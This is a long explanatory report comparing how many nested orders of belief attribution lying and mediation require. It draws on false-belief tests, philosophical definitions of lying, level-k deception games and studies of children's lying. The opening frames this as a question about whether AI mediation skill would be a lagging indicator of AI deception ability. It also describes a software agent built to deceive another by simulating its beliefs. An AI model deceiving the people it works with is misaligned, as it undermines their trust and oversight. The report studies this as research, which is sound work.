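# How many orders of belief attribution mediation needs, compared with deception

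## What is being counted when lying is compared with mediation?

Belief attribution is reasoning about what someone else believes. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these. Attributions can nest, as when a woman selling her car thinks the buyer thinks she is in a hurry. Lying and mediating both seem to draw on this ability. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines a liar as someone who says what they believe to be false in order to make somebody else believe it. A mediator is a third party who helps others agree but cannot impose terms, and the people they help often hide their real limits from each other.

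Mediation looks like the more demanding of the two, if only because it involves more people. That suggests a hypothesis: mediation needs more nested levels of attribution than lying, so the ability to mediate arrives later. If this holds for AI systems, skill at mediation would be a lagging indicator of skill at deception, a sign that appears only after the development it should signal, and nobody could use it as an early warning. (The "so" depends on some further premises about how abilities develop.)

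No published work seems to state the hypothesis in exactly this form. The closest ideas are theories of why humans evolved theory of mind, several of which are reviewed in *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015). The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that theory of mind evolved because it helped humans deceive and manipulate rivals, while the Vygotskian hypothesis is that it helped them cooperate. A third proposal is that people need nested belief attribution for dealings that mix cooperation with competition, such as negotiation. Combined with the view that deception needs fewer orders, this proposal gives most of the hypothesis. But *Negotiating with other minds* also cites simulations in which simple associative learning produces deceptive-looking behaviour, and others in which equally simple mechanisms produce cooperation, so it isn't obvious how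 many orders either deception or mediation needs.

### One car and two limits

Suppose the seller of a used car will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 80 (in hundreds of dollars). Each figure is a reservation value, the worst price that party would accept. Each party knows only its own limit, and the mediator knows neither. Any price between 60 and 80, a range called the zone of agreement, leaves both parties better off than no deal. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so every deal in the zone creates a total gain of 20, and the price only determines each party's share. If the seller's limit were 85, the zone would be empty and no mediator could help.

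The order of an attribution is the number of nested mental states that a reasoner attributes, not counting the reasoner's own thought. If a seller thinks of a buyer, "He has raised his offer twice this morning", her thought is zero-order because it concerns only behaviour. "He believes the car is sound" is first-order. "His limit is 80" is also first-order, because a limit is a preference, and preferences and intentions count as well as beliefs. "He believes my limit is 70" is second-order because it attributes to the buyer a belief about her preference. His mistake helps her, because a buyer who thinks she won't accept less than 70 won't offer 65.

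Counting intentions along with beliefs is common in this literature. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), for instance, classes as second-order a player's thought that the opponent expects her to intend a certain final move. In a negotiation, the seller needs to know what the buyer would accept. The buyer's bank balance is only evidence about that, even when he has exactly 80 in the bank and his limit could be called a plain fact.

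### The false-belief tests

Psychologists test for first-order attribution with a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, in a paper on young children's "understanding of deception". A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look. Those who say "in the cupboard" have attributed a false belief to him, while those who say "in the drawer" have only reported where the chocolate is. Perner and Wimmer added a second-order version in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and each later hears separately that it has moved to the church. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has also heard about the move. Children begin to pass spoken first-order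 tests at around four and second-order ones one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017).

Arslan and colleagues used a variant of the test that gives each order its own answer. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, without noticing that Murat sees her through the window. After both children leave, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The test question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The TV stand is the zero-order answer because the chocolate is really there. The toy box is the first-order answer because Murat believes it is there. The drawer is the correct, second-order answer because Ayla thinks Murat believes it is still there. The 72 five- and six-year-olds tested answered correctly 17% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order,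 one order short of correct, and 29% were zero-order.

### Converting between counts

Different fields assign different numbers to the same thought. The table converts two of the seller's thoughts from one field's numbering to another's. The second is the main example, and the first shows an easy mistake to make when converting.

| System | What it counts | "He believes the car is sound" | "He believes my limit is 70" |
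|---|---|---|---|
| Order, as defined above | Mental states attributed, leaving out the reasoner's own thought | 1 | 2 |
| Orders of intentionality | The same, plus the reasoner's own thought | 2 | 3 |
| Game theorists' orders of belief | Beliefs, including the reasoner's own, but not the preference at the bottom | 2 | 2 |
| Level-k models | Steps of best response | about 2, if she acts on it | about 3, if she acts on it |

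Orders of intentionality are easy to convert to orders of belief attribution by subtracting one. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that the first order of intentionality is the mental state of the person being tested, and the second is that person's inference about someone else.

Game theory counts orders of belief differently, which can cause confusion. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) defines a first-order belief as one agent's belief about the other agents' preferences and rationality. The seller's belief that the buyer's limit is 80 is first-order both in that sense and in the sense used here, but only by coincidence. Game theorists count her belief but not his preference, while the convention here counts his preference but not her belief. When the nest ends in a fact about the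 world, such as the state of the car, the game theorists' count is one higher than the order used here.

In a level-k model, a player of level *k* best responds to players of level *k* − 1, down to an unstrategic level 0. A level-1 seller needs only a forecast of what the buyer will do, which is zero-order reasoning. A level-2 seller must attribute a goal and a forecast to the buyer. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij accordingly equate one step of such reasoning with roughly zero-order theory of mind, and an earlier estimate that people average 1.5 steps across a range of games with roughly first-order. The match is only rough because levels describe how somebody plays and so leave out any thought that the seller never acts on.

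The order of an attribution also depends on who is thinking it. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, gives "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym" as a second-order attribution. It is second-order for an onlooker but first-order for Bob, because his own knowing is not something he has to attribute to someone else. Top and colleagues deal with this by defining order as the number of times a reasoner switches perspective. They contrast this with nesting depth, an older measure in logic that rises with every "knows" or "believes" in a formula. "I believe that I believe my limit is 60" has a nesting depth of two, though the seller thinking it never switches perspective.

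Even a correct count of the nested verbs can overstate the reasoning involved. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, use the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move and know that the others watched too, that one event gives the answer without any need to work through four layers. The paper therefore proposes a measure called effective order, which takes the chain one name at a time (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), finds the latest event that settles each stage, and counts the different events. In Hi-ToM, a published test for language models, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories correctly answered 6.7% of true fourth-order questions, against 41.7% of fourth-order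 questions that allowed a shortcut.

The same thing happens in the car sale. If the buyer announces "80 is my ceiling" in front of everyone, that settles both what the seller thinks the buyer will pay and what the mediator thinks the seller thinks. If the buyer whispers it to the mediator, the seller doesn't hear it, and the two beliefs can differ.

### Possible, successful, or fully rational

Suppose the seller asks for 75. How many orders did that take? It depends on what the number is supposed to measure.

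The act is possible with zero orders of belief attribution, because she can copy the price from an advertisement for a similar car without considering what this buyer wants or believes.

Whether the price succeeds against a particular buyer depends on how he reasons. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents played four strictly competitive games. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents of lower order, and a third order added little. When the players share a goal, extra depth can do harm. In Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose A or B and scored points only when their choices differed. Agents that could see their partner's last move scored the maximum of 75 whenever their orders differed by one,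 and 0 when their orders were equal or two apart. Two first-order agents fail because each correctly sees the need to adjust but wrongly assumes that the other won't, like oncoming drivers who both swerve to the same side. The number of orders needed to succeed therefore depends on both reasoners and can't be determined from the act alone.

For full equilibrium reasoning, game theorists commonly assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is, and so on without end. De Weerd and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving the players theory of mind of any order. Börgers and Li show where the layers come from in the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price. Economists call such a procedure a "mechanism", meaning fixed rules that turn the parties' messages into a deal or no deal. The seller wants to ask for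 just under what the buyer will offer. To guess his offer, she has to guess what he believes about her limit. He faces the same problem about her, so potentially infinitely many layers of belief matter.

The same act can therefore have a count of zero, of one or two, or of infinity, depending on the standard, which makes it easy to bias the comparison between lying and mediation. Comparing the minimum a lie requires with the equilibrium analysis of a bargain will make mediation appear to need more orders, and swapping the standards could reverse the result. A fair comparison applies the same standard to both. The minimum possible order and the order that works against ordinary opponents are the useful standards for deciding which ability comes first, because people lie and mediate even though they generally cannot explicitly carry out the endless recursion that common knowledge requires.

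### Depth and breadth

Depth is the number of nested levels of belief attribution, and breadth is the number of minds a reasoner tracks. A mediator who estimates both parties' limits tracks two minds at a depth of one. A seller who thinks "he believes my limit is 70" tracks one other mind at a depth of two.

Top and colleagues describe a notation, from earlier work by Kaneko and Suzuki, that distinguishes the mediator's reasoning from the seller's by listing every chain of agents in a thought. Leaving out the reasoner, the mediator's list is (seller), (buyer), and the seller's is (buyer, seller). With *n* people present, and a change of perspective at every step, a reasoner has (*n* − 1)<sup>*k*</sup> possible chains of order *k*. With two people, there is one chain at every order. With three, there are two chains at first order, four at second and eight at third. The mediator's four second-order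 chains are what the seller thinks about the buyer, what the buyer thinks about the seller, and what each of them thinks about the mediator. The mediator doesn't have to follow all four, but has more chains to choose from, and to confuse, than a reasoner in a two-person exchange.

Mediation could therefore be harder than lying even at the same order. If it develops later, the reason might be breadth, whereas the hypothesis as stated is about depth. Lies can also be broad. For example, a seller who tells the buyer one story and her bank another must keep track of two sets of beliefs.

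Reasoners can sometimes model fewer minds than there are people involved. De Weerd and colleagues simulated groups of five agents, with theory of mind up to the third order, playing the Mod game, a version of rock-paper-scissors for many players. Each agent modelled a single typical opponent instead of four separate ones. That works when everyone wants the same kind of thing. A mediator between a seller and a buyer would learn very little from a model of the typical party, because one wants a high price and the other a low one.

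## How many orders of belief does a lie need in principle?

Suppose the car was once in a serious crash, and the seller tells the buyer that it has never been in one. She can tell this lie with a lot of reasoning about his mind or with none.

### A ladder of deception

At zero order, she says the car is accident-free because saying so has worked before. She has sold several cars, and the ones she advertised that way sold quickly. She kept the phrase without asking why it works, and she doesn't have to attribute any beliefs to buyers. This kind of learning can achieve a lot. In *Deceived while Rational*, a lecture on game theory and deception, Crawford (2019) remarks that with enough repetition under stable conditions "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". But habit is little help in a new situation, such as when the buyer turns out to be a mechanic.

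At first order, she wants him to believe that the car has never crashed. With that goal, she can choose between methods she has never tried by considering what he would conclude from each. She might hide the repair invoice, or park with the mismatched door against a wall.

At second order, she also manages what he believes about her own beliefs or aims. If he suspects that she knows more than she is telling him, she might volunteer a small fault, such as a sticking window, so that he thinks she is being frank. This normally helps with the first-order aim, but a liar can pursue the second-order aim without expecting to achieve the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a crime boss, Maximilian, who tells a henchman that there are no informants in his organization. Maximilian secretly thinks the henchman is an informant, so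 he doesn't expect to convince him. He wants the henchman to think that Maximilian believes it.

Higher orders become relevant when the hearer expects this sort of management. The encyclopedia's example is a joke, reputedly Sigmund Freud's favourite, about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully says, "To Pinsk." Trofim calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think he was going to Minsk, when Trofim knows perfectly well that he is going to Pinsk.

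If Trofim is right, Pavel was attempting a double bluff, telling the truth to someone he expected to disbelieve it. "He thinks I want him to believe I'm going to Pinsk" is a third-order thought. Trofim attributes that thought to Pavel, so his own thought is fourth-order. The encyclopedia then describes a more devious Pavel who is going to Minsk and says "Pinsk" so that Trofim will think he has spotted a double bluff. That plan is fifth-order. An ordinary liar on his way to Minsk would also say "Pinsk", but he needs only a first-order thought.

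These counts include everything in the plan when it is fully spelled out. But if Pavel has merely noticed that Trofim always believes the opposite of what he hears, a first-order thought is enough for the double bluff.

### What the definitions require

Philosophers disagree about how many orders of belief attribution a lie needs. On the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This definition requires first-order attribution and is close to the one Top and colleagues use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses sixteen others. The table gives the highest order of attribution in several of them, for a lie about a plain fact such as the crash.

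| Definition | What the liar does or intends | Highest order |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Behaves in a way whose function is to misinform others or deprive them of true information | 0 |
| Traditional | Intends the hearer to believe the statement | 1 |
| Williams | Intends the hearer to believe that the speaker believes it | 2 |
| Faulkner | Also intends the hearer to believe that the speaker intends him to believe it | 3 |
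| Simpson | Also intends the hearer to believe that the speaker intends him to believe that she believes it | 4 |
| Stokke | Proposes that the statement become common ground | No limit |

Paul Faulkner and David Simpson think a lie needs the higher orders of belief because it betrays trust in a way that other deception doesn't. The seller who leaves a forged service record on the passenger seat wants the buyer to draw his own conclusion, but when she tells him the car has never crashed, she wants him to take her word for it. She therefore has to present herself as sincere, and she wants him to notice that she is trying to convince him.

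Andreas Stokke's definition sets no upper limit on orders of belief because of what "common ground" means. A statement is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Under his definition, a liar need not intend to deceive. Fallis (2010) notes in *Lying and Deception* that several other philosophers have also dropped that condition. One of their examples is a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess.

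None of these definitions measures how much thinking a lie takes. Philosophers designed them to settle other questions, such as whether the student is lying and how a lie differs from a forged service record. The relevant lies for a comparison with mediation are the successful ones, which leave the hearer with a false belief.

A person can also lie without deceiving anyone. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so he has lied without deceiving the guards about where the comrade is. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This again requires first-order belief attribution. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also allow for unintentional deception, which requires no attribution.

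Deception does not need a false statement either. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied on the traditional definition, but she needs the same first-order thought as a liar, namely that John will believe she hasn't seen Valentino.

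### Does speaking itself need more?

Even an honest statement can seem to need more than one order. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed an analysis of what it is to mean something by an utterance. Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, adopts a modified version with three clauses:

1. The speaker intends the hearer to respond in a particular way.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise the first intention.
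3. The speaker does not intend to deceive the hearer about either of these intentions.

A liar can satisfy all three clauses, since the seller hides the crash but not her wish to convince the buyer. When the intended response is a belief, the second clause is third-order. The seller wants the buyer to recognise that she intends him to believe the car is sound.

Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, reaches the same figure. He argues that a fully competent speaker must be capable of at least third-order intentions, and a fully competent hearer of at least fourth-order attributions, because the hearer has to recognise the speaker's whole intention. (Sperber numbers orders as this report does, counting "She intends me to believe that it is time to go home" as second-order.) On this view, a truthful remark about the weather needs three orders, just as a lie about the crash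 does.

One reply is that such analyses overstate what speakers compute. Sperber himself finds it plausible that young children go through a stage of stopping at the second order, and that adults don't systematically attend to the further layers. He still maintains that every layer may play a role in inference, whether or not the speaker is conscious of it.

Moore's more radical reply is that some acts have the structure Grice described but require far less cognitive ability. Someone who shouts "Don't touch me!" wants a change in behaviour, and someone who points may only want another person to turn and look. Orang-utans and bonobos point to show an experimenter where to find a hidden tool needed to feed them. To do this, an ape must partly understand what others are trying to do and what they have seen, but it doesn't need a concept of belief.

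Moore makes an exception for deception. He grants that people who deceive sometimes intend to change a belief, and that for their utterances "a concept of belief may be necessary". So even on his less demanding account of communication, an intentional liar may still need first-order belief attribution.

The dispute also matters less here than it might seem, because a mediator who passes on an offer means something by her words, just as the seller does. If Grice's extra layers count towards lying, they must count towards mediation too.

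### Lying about a limit

The crash is a fact about the car, but parties to a negotiation also lie about their limits. Suppose the seller would take 60 but says, "I can't go below 75." She wants the buyer to believe that her limit is 75. A limit counts as a preference, so this lie is second-order, one order above the lie about the crash. The four middle rows of the table all rise by one for the same reason.

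Estimating the same limit takes only first-order belief attribution, whether the buyer or a mediator does it. For this pair of tasks, lying needs one more order than estimating the limit, the opposite of what we would expect from the hypothesis.

The lie drops to first order if the seller wants the buyer to believe only that any offer under 75 will fail, because that is a belief about her behaviour. But the estimate can also drop, to zero order, because the buyer can predict that she will accept 60 without attributing any preference to her. The lie still needs one more order than the estimate, as long as we analyse both tasks the same way.

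A more serious difficulty is that someone estimating a limit may have to deal with lies about it. A mediator who hears a party give her limit as 75 and suspects a bluff might think, "She wants me to believe that her limit is 75." That thought is third-order, one above the lie. A mediator who just takes something off every limit she hears doesn't need that thought. The comparison depends partly on whether good mediators can rely on such shortcuts.

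A negotiator who makes a false statement about his limit may not always be lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions, each of whom knows that the other knows this. Neither is vouching for the truth of what he says about his limit, so on Carson's definition neither is lying. Roy Sorensen, by contrast, counts some negotiators' falsehoods as bald-faced lies. A hearer who gives such statements no weight won't acquire a false belief from them, whether or not they are lies.

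### Why anyone believes a liar

Economists study this problem with sender-receiver games. The sender, who knows something the receiver doesn't, sends a message, and the receiver then acts. In the simplest versions the message is "cheap talk", which means that sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, whether it is true or false, and commits nobody to anything.

When two players' interests are directly opposed, standard theory implies that in equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, the sender's message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. Crawford explains that if the message helped the receiver choose, it would raise his payoff and so lower the sender's, and she would do better to send something uninformative. The receiver can't protect himself by believing the opposite of whatever he hears, because the sender could then mislead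 him with the truth.

In practice, enemies often fool each other with messages that are easy to fake. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the D-Day landings in Normandy. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans over-defended Calais.

Crawford accounts for such cases with a level-k model, which drops the assumption that everyone reasons all the way to equilibrium. In games without communication, level 0 usually stands for a player who chooses at random. In Crawford's model, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it, because people who receive a message, even from an enemy, seem to start by working out its literal meaning. A level-1 sender lies because she expects the receiver to believe her. A level-2 receiver expects a lie and acts as if the opposite of the message were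 true. A level-3 sender expects this and tells the truth.

Crawford finds levels 2 and 3 in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy Main Road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao remembers a military maxim that "a show of force is best where you are weak", concludes that the fires are a bluff, and rides into the ambush. Crawford puts Kongming at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2.

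A level-3 plan is roughly second-order, because the innermost layer of a level-k plan is a prediction of what the receiver will do. Pavel's double bluff on the train was third-order because its innermost layer was something Trofim would believe.

Kongming's plan would have failed against a simpler general, who would have taken the campfires at face value, chosen the Main Road and escaped. A deceiver therefore has to reason further than the target, usually by one step, but going too far can be as bad as not going far enough.

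Crawford's 2003 model includes both level-k players and sophisticated ones, who know roughly how common each type is. When sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender picks the message that deceives the most common kind of level-k receiver. When sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as it would be without communication.

An experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer (2010), which Crawford describes, illustrates these steps with numbers. They modelled it on a stock analyst who inflated his ratings. The sender sees a true number from 1 to 5 and reports a number, and then the receiver picks one. The receiver does best by picking the true number. The sender does best if the receiver picks a number higher than the true one by a fixed bias, which was 0, 1 or 2 depending on the version.

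Suppose the true number is 2 and the bias is 1, so the sender wants the receiver to pick 3. The table shows what he picks, depending on how much she inflates her report and how much he subtracts from it.

| Sender's report | Receiver takes off 0 | Receiver takes off 1 | Receiver takes off 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (inflated by 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (inflated by 2) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 (inflated by 3) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

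The sender gets the 3 she wants only when she adds exactly one more than the receiver subtracts. If he subtracts as much as she adds, he picks the true number, 2. If she reports 5 and he believes her, he picks 5, which is further from her target than the truth is.

With a bias of 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as standard theory predicts. With a bias of 2, the theory predicts that reports carry no information and that receivers always pick 3. But reports still tended to rise with the true number, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. The choices were close to those of level-1, level-2 and level-3 players. Lies succeeded in this game because many people keep some of their initial trust even when they know the other side has a reason to exaggerate.

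### A dealer that simulates its customer

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) presents a program in which one software agent, Donald, tries to deceive another, Ivan. In the worked example, Donald is a car dealer, and Ivan asks him whether a certain BMW is safe.

Donald believes that the car isn't safe, but he wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy it. He also believes that Ivan believes a safe car is worth buying. To choose an answer, Donald simulates the effect of each one on Ivan. The simulated Ivan concludes that he should buy the car if Donald says it is safe, but not if Donald says it is unsafe. All of this is first-order, since Donald attributes beliefs to Ivan but no beliefs about anyone else's beliefs.

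Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his model of Ivan. Each is 0.8, so the estimate is about 0.51. Donald is "reckless" in this example and attempts deception whenever the estimate is at least 0.25, so he says that the car is safe. Ivan is "sceptical" and believes only sources he trusts at 0.75 or more. He trusts Donald at 0.8, so he believes him and concludes that he should buy the car. A human dealer might have wondered what Ivan thought of his honesty, which would be second-order reasoning. The program uses a single number for trust instead.

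Sarkadi and colleagues distinguish deceiving from lying. They define a deceiver as someone who intends another person to believe something the deceiver believes is false, in pursuit of a further goal. Donald's answer about the BMW is a lie, but he could have deceived Ivan with a true statement if he had expected Ivan to draw a false conclusion from it. The deceiver must also have a model of the target's mind, so it wouldn't be deception if Donald answered at random and Ivan happened to form a false belief. This requirement excludes the zero-order seller with her lucky phrase, who would be a liar under Smith's definition. Whether deception can be zero-order therefore depends partly on the definition, although the buyer is misled either way.

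The program also produced false beliefs that Donald hadn't planned. In one run Ivan's trust was only 0.4, which cut the estimated chance of deceiving him to about 0.26. Donald was set to "cautious" and needed at least 0.75, so he told the truth. But Ivan was a sceptic, which in this program means that he believed the opposite of what an untrusted source told him. In the car sale example, he heard that the car was unsafe and concluded that it was safe and that he should buy it. To bring this about on purpose, as Kongming did with his campfires, Donald would need a higher order of theory of mind than Sarkadi and colleagues gave him.

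## At what order do people begin to lie, and to lie well?

The car seller could tell her lie without thinking about the buyer's mind, or by reasoning through several layers of belief. To find out how many layers real liars use, psychologists mostly study children, who vary widely in which belief tests they can pass. They give a child a reason to lie, test the same child's belief attribution separately, and check whether lying correlates with performance on the belief tests.

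### The forbidden toy

In the most common experiment, an adult tells a child not to peek at a covered toy, then leaves the child alone with it for about a minute while a hidden camera records. When the adult returns, she asks whether the child peeked, then what the child thinks the toy is, and why. The last two questions expose careless liars, because a child who says "No" and then "It's a duck!" has revealed that they peeked. Psychologists call the skill of avoiding such slips semantic leakage control.

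Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee published a study of this kind in 2008, with 150 children aged three to eight. According to Artful Parent's *Children who start lying around three or four often aren't showing a character flaw*, 82% of the children peeked and 64% of the peekers denied it, so about 79 children lied. The first denial was associated with success on first-order belief tests. Keeping up the pretence was associated with success on second-order tests, and children rarely managed it before seven or eight. Older children were about as likely to lie as younger ones, but they lied better.

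In a 2007 study, Talwar, Gordon and Lee told 172 children aged six to eleven not to look at the answer to a trivia question. About half looked, and most of those denied it. Many then let slip something they could only have known by looking. Older children made fewer of these slips, and so did children who scored higher on tests of second-order belief.

Starting a lie may take only one order of belief attribution, and the correlation between sustaining a lie and passing second-order tests doesn't show that sustaining one takes two. A child who pretends not to recognise the duck may well be thinking, "She believes I don't know what it is", which is second-order. But the thought "If I say duck, she'll realise I looked" would prevent the same slip, and it is first-order because looking is something the child did. Children who can follow a complicated story about who knows what may simply be better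 at keeping track of their own story.

### Lies that come too early

Many children lie before they can pass even a first-order test. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, describes an experiment by Angela Evans and Kang Lee in which 80% of 65 two- and three-year-olds peeked at a toy. About a quarter of the two-year-olds then lied about it, as did 90% of the children over 43 months. Yet most children fail the spoken false-belief test until they are about four. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* raises the question of whether such young children can deliberately create a false belief at all.

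A young child's false denials may not be lies. A child who has found that saying "No" tends to end an awkward conversation can say it with zero orders of belief attribution, as the seller did with her lucky phrase.

Misleading someone about an object's location seems harder than denying a misdeed. *Individual and Contextual Factors Involved in School-Age Children's Self-Serving Dishonest Behavior* (Prodan, 2023) cites a 1992 experiment by Joan Peskin in which children could keep a prize by lying about its location. 29% of three-year-olds did so, compared with 87% of five-year-olds. This fits the idea that lying about a location, unlike simply denying something, usually requires some grasp of what the other person will believe.

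Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989), in *Small-scale deceit*, watched 50 children between two and a half and five play a hide-and-seek board game that gave them chances to lay false trails. They took the children's tactics as evidence of deception, and so of some theory of mind, before four. If they are right, spoken tests underestimate young children, and some early lies may be first-order.

### Does learning about beliefs make children lie?

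A correlation can't show whether understanding beliefs leads children to lie, so Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues ran a training experiment in 2015, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the researcher wasn't looking. The researcher then asked where it was and always picked the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by lying. Ding and colleagues selected 42 children, aged about three, who told the truth in all ten rounds.

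They randomly assigned these children to six sessions of training in either theory of mind or reasoning about quantities. In the theory-of-mind sessions, a child might discover that a pencil box held something other than pencils, then work out what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. When the children played the hiding game again, those trained in theory of mind lied more than the others, and the difference lasted for 30 days.

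This is the best evidence that first-order attribution helps children start lying. The children probably didn't just learn from playing the hiding game that pointing to the empty cup wins candy, which would be zero-order learning. They had already lost ten times without learning that, and the control group had played just as much. Some other part of the training could still have made the difference, such as practice in ignoring what one knows to be true.

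Results from studies that follow children over time are weaker and less consistent. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times at four-month intervals, using a similar hiding game with stickers as prizes. The children were four and a half on average at the first test. Belief understanding at the first test predicted lying at the second (a standardised effect of 0.24), and belief understanding at the second predicted lying at the third (0.26). Lying did not predict later belief understanding.

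These effects are modest. A child who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief tests later told a little under one extra lie in ten rounds, after allowing for earlier lying, age, verbal ability, self-control and other factors. The two sets of tests that predicted lying were entirely first-order. Wang and colleagues added a second-order test only in the final round of testing, so it could not be used to predict later lying.

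Other researchers have found different links, or none. Zhao and colleagues (2021) followed 97 three- and four-year-olds in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children*. Children who understood that people can want different things were more likely to lie four months later, but false-belief scores did not predict whether they lied. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Talwar and others that tested children at four and again at six and found no association between lying and theory of mind, either at the time or later.

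The result about desires is less damaging to a first-order account than it looks, because attributing a desire is first-order, just as attributing a belief is. Children generally learn first that people can want different things, then that someone who hasn't seen a thing doesn't know about it, and finally that people can hold false beliefs. All three are first-order, so counting orders misses part of what makes an attribution difficult, and a child could be ready to lie before passing the hardest first-order test.

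Meta-analyses find a small but real link between children's theory of mind and their lying. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23. This means that about 5% of the variation in lying (0.23 squared) goes with variation in theory of mind. Wang and colleagues cite another meta-analysis from the same year that found a correlation of 0.17.

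Lee and Imuta also compared kinds of lying and kinds of test. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously, as the toy experiments would suggest. But first-order tests were more closely related to lying than second-order tests were. We might have expected the reverse if second-order attribution were the main difference between good liars and beginners, although this comparison covers all kinds of lying, not just keeping up a lie.

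### Telling the truth to deceive

A simple lie works on a trusting opponent. In *Children's second-order lying*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2018) had children play against a wary one. The child hid a coin in one hand and told the opponent which hand to choose. The opponent knew the child might be lying and didn't always follow the advice, so to keep winning, the child had to mix lies with truths that the opponent would disbelieve. Children could do this by age four.

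The name "second-order lying" doesn't show how many orders of belief attribution the task needs. Fully spelled out, the child's plan is third-order, like Pavel's double bluff on the train: "He thinks I want him to believe the coin is in my left hand." But "He expects me to point to the empty hand" is only first-order, because it attributes one belief, about what the child will do. A child could also just notice that the opponent went the other way last time. Prodan calls this kind of deception "elementary" because a player can adjust to the opponent's moves over many rounds without inventing and defending a story.

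Fu and colleagues found that success with the coin was related to only one of their measures, an understanding of second-order ignorance. Scores on second-order false belief were unrelated to success. In the ice-cream van story, asking whether John knows that Mary knows where the van is tests second-order ignorance, and the answer is no. Asking where John thinks Mary will go tests second-order false belief, and the child has to say what John wrongly supposes. Both questions are second-order because they concern one person's state of mind about another's.

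This contradicts the simple version of the ladder of deception, in which children pass a second-order test before they begin to outwit suspicious opponents. The four-year-olds could outwit such opponents before they could reliably pass the test. Either the coin game can be won with less than second-order attribution, or the usual second-order test requires more than that, and probably both are true. The form of the test certainly affects the results. Five- and six-year-olds usually failed Arslan and colleagues' story with three hiding places. Wang and colleagues used a story with two places and asked for an explanation as well, and children who were just over five scored 1.31 out of 2 on average.

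Cooperation can also bring out second-order reasoning that some competitive games don't. In experiments by Grueneisen and colleagues (2015), 104 six-year-olds used second-order beliefs to coordinate with a partner. The researchers contrast this with a computerised competitive game in which nine- and ten-year-olds reliably passed only the first-order version. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but these results give no sign that children learn to use second-order attribution to compete before they can use it to cooperate.

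Sher, Koenig and Rustichini (2014), in *Children's strategic theory of mind*, studied strategic play across a wider age range, three to nine, and compared the children with adults. Blakey (2014), in *Now we know why it's so hard to deceive children*, describes their two games. In one, a sender who knew which of two boxes held a sweet pointed to a box, and a receiver then chose one. The receiver kept the sweet if they chose the right box, and otherwise the sender did.

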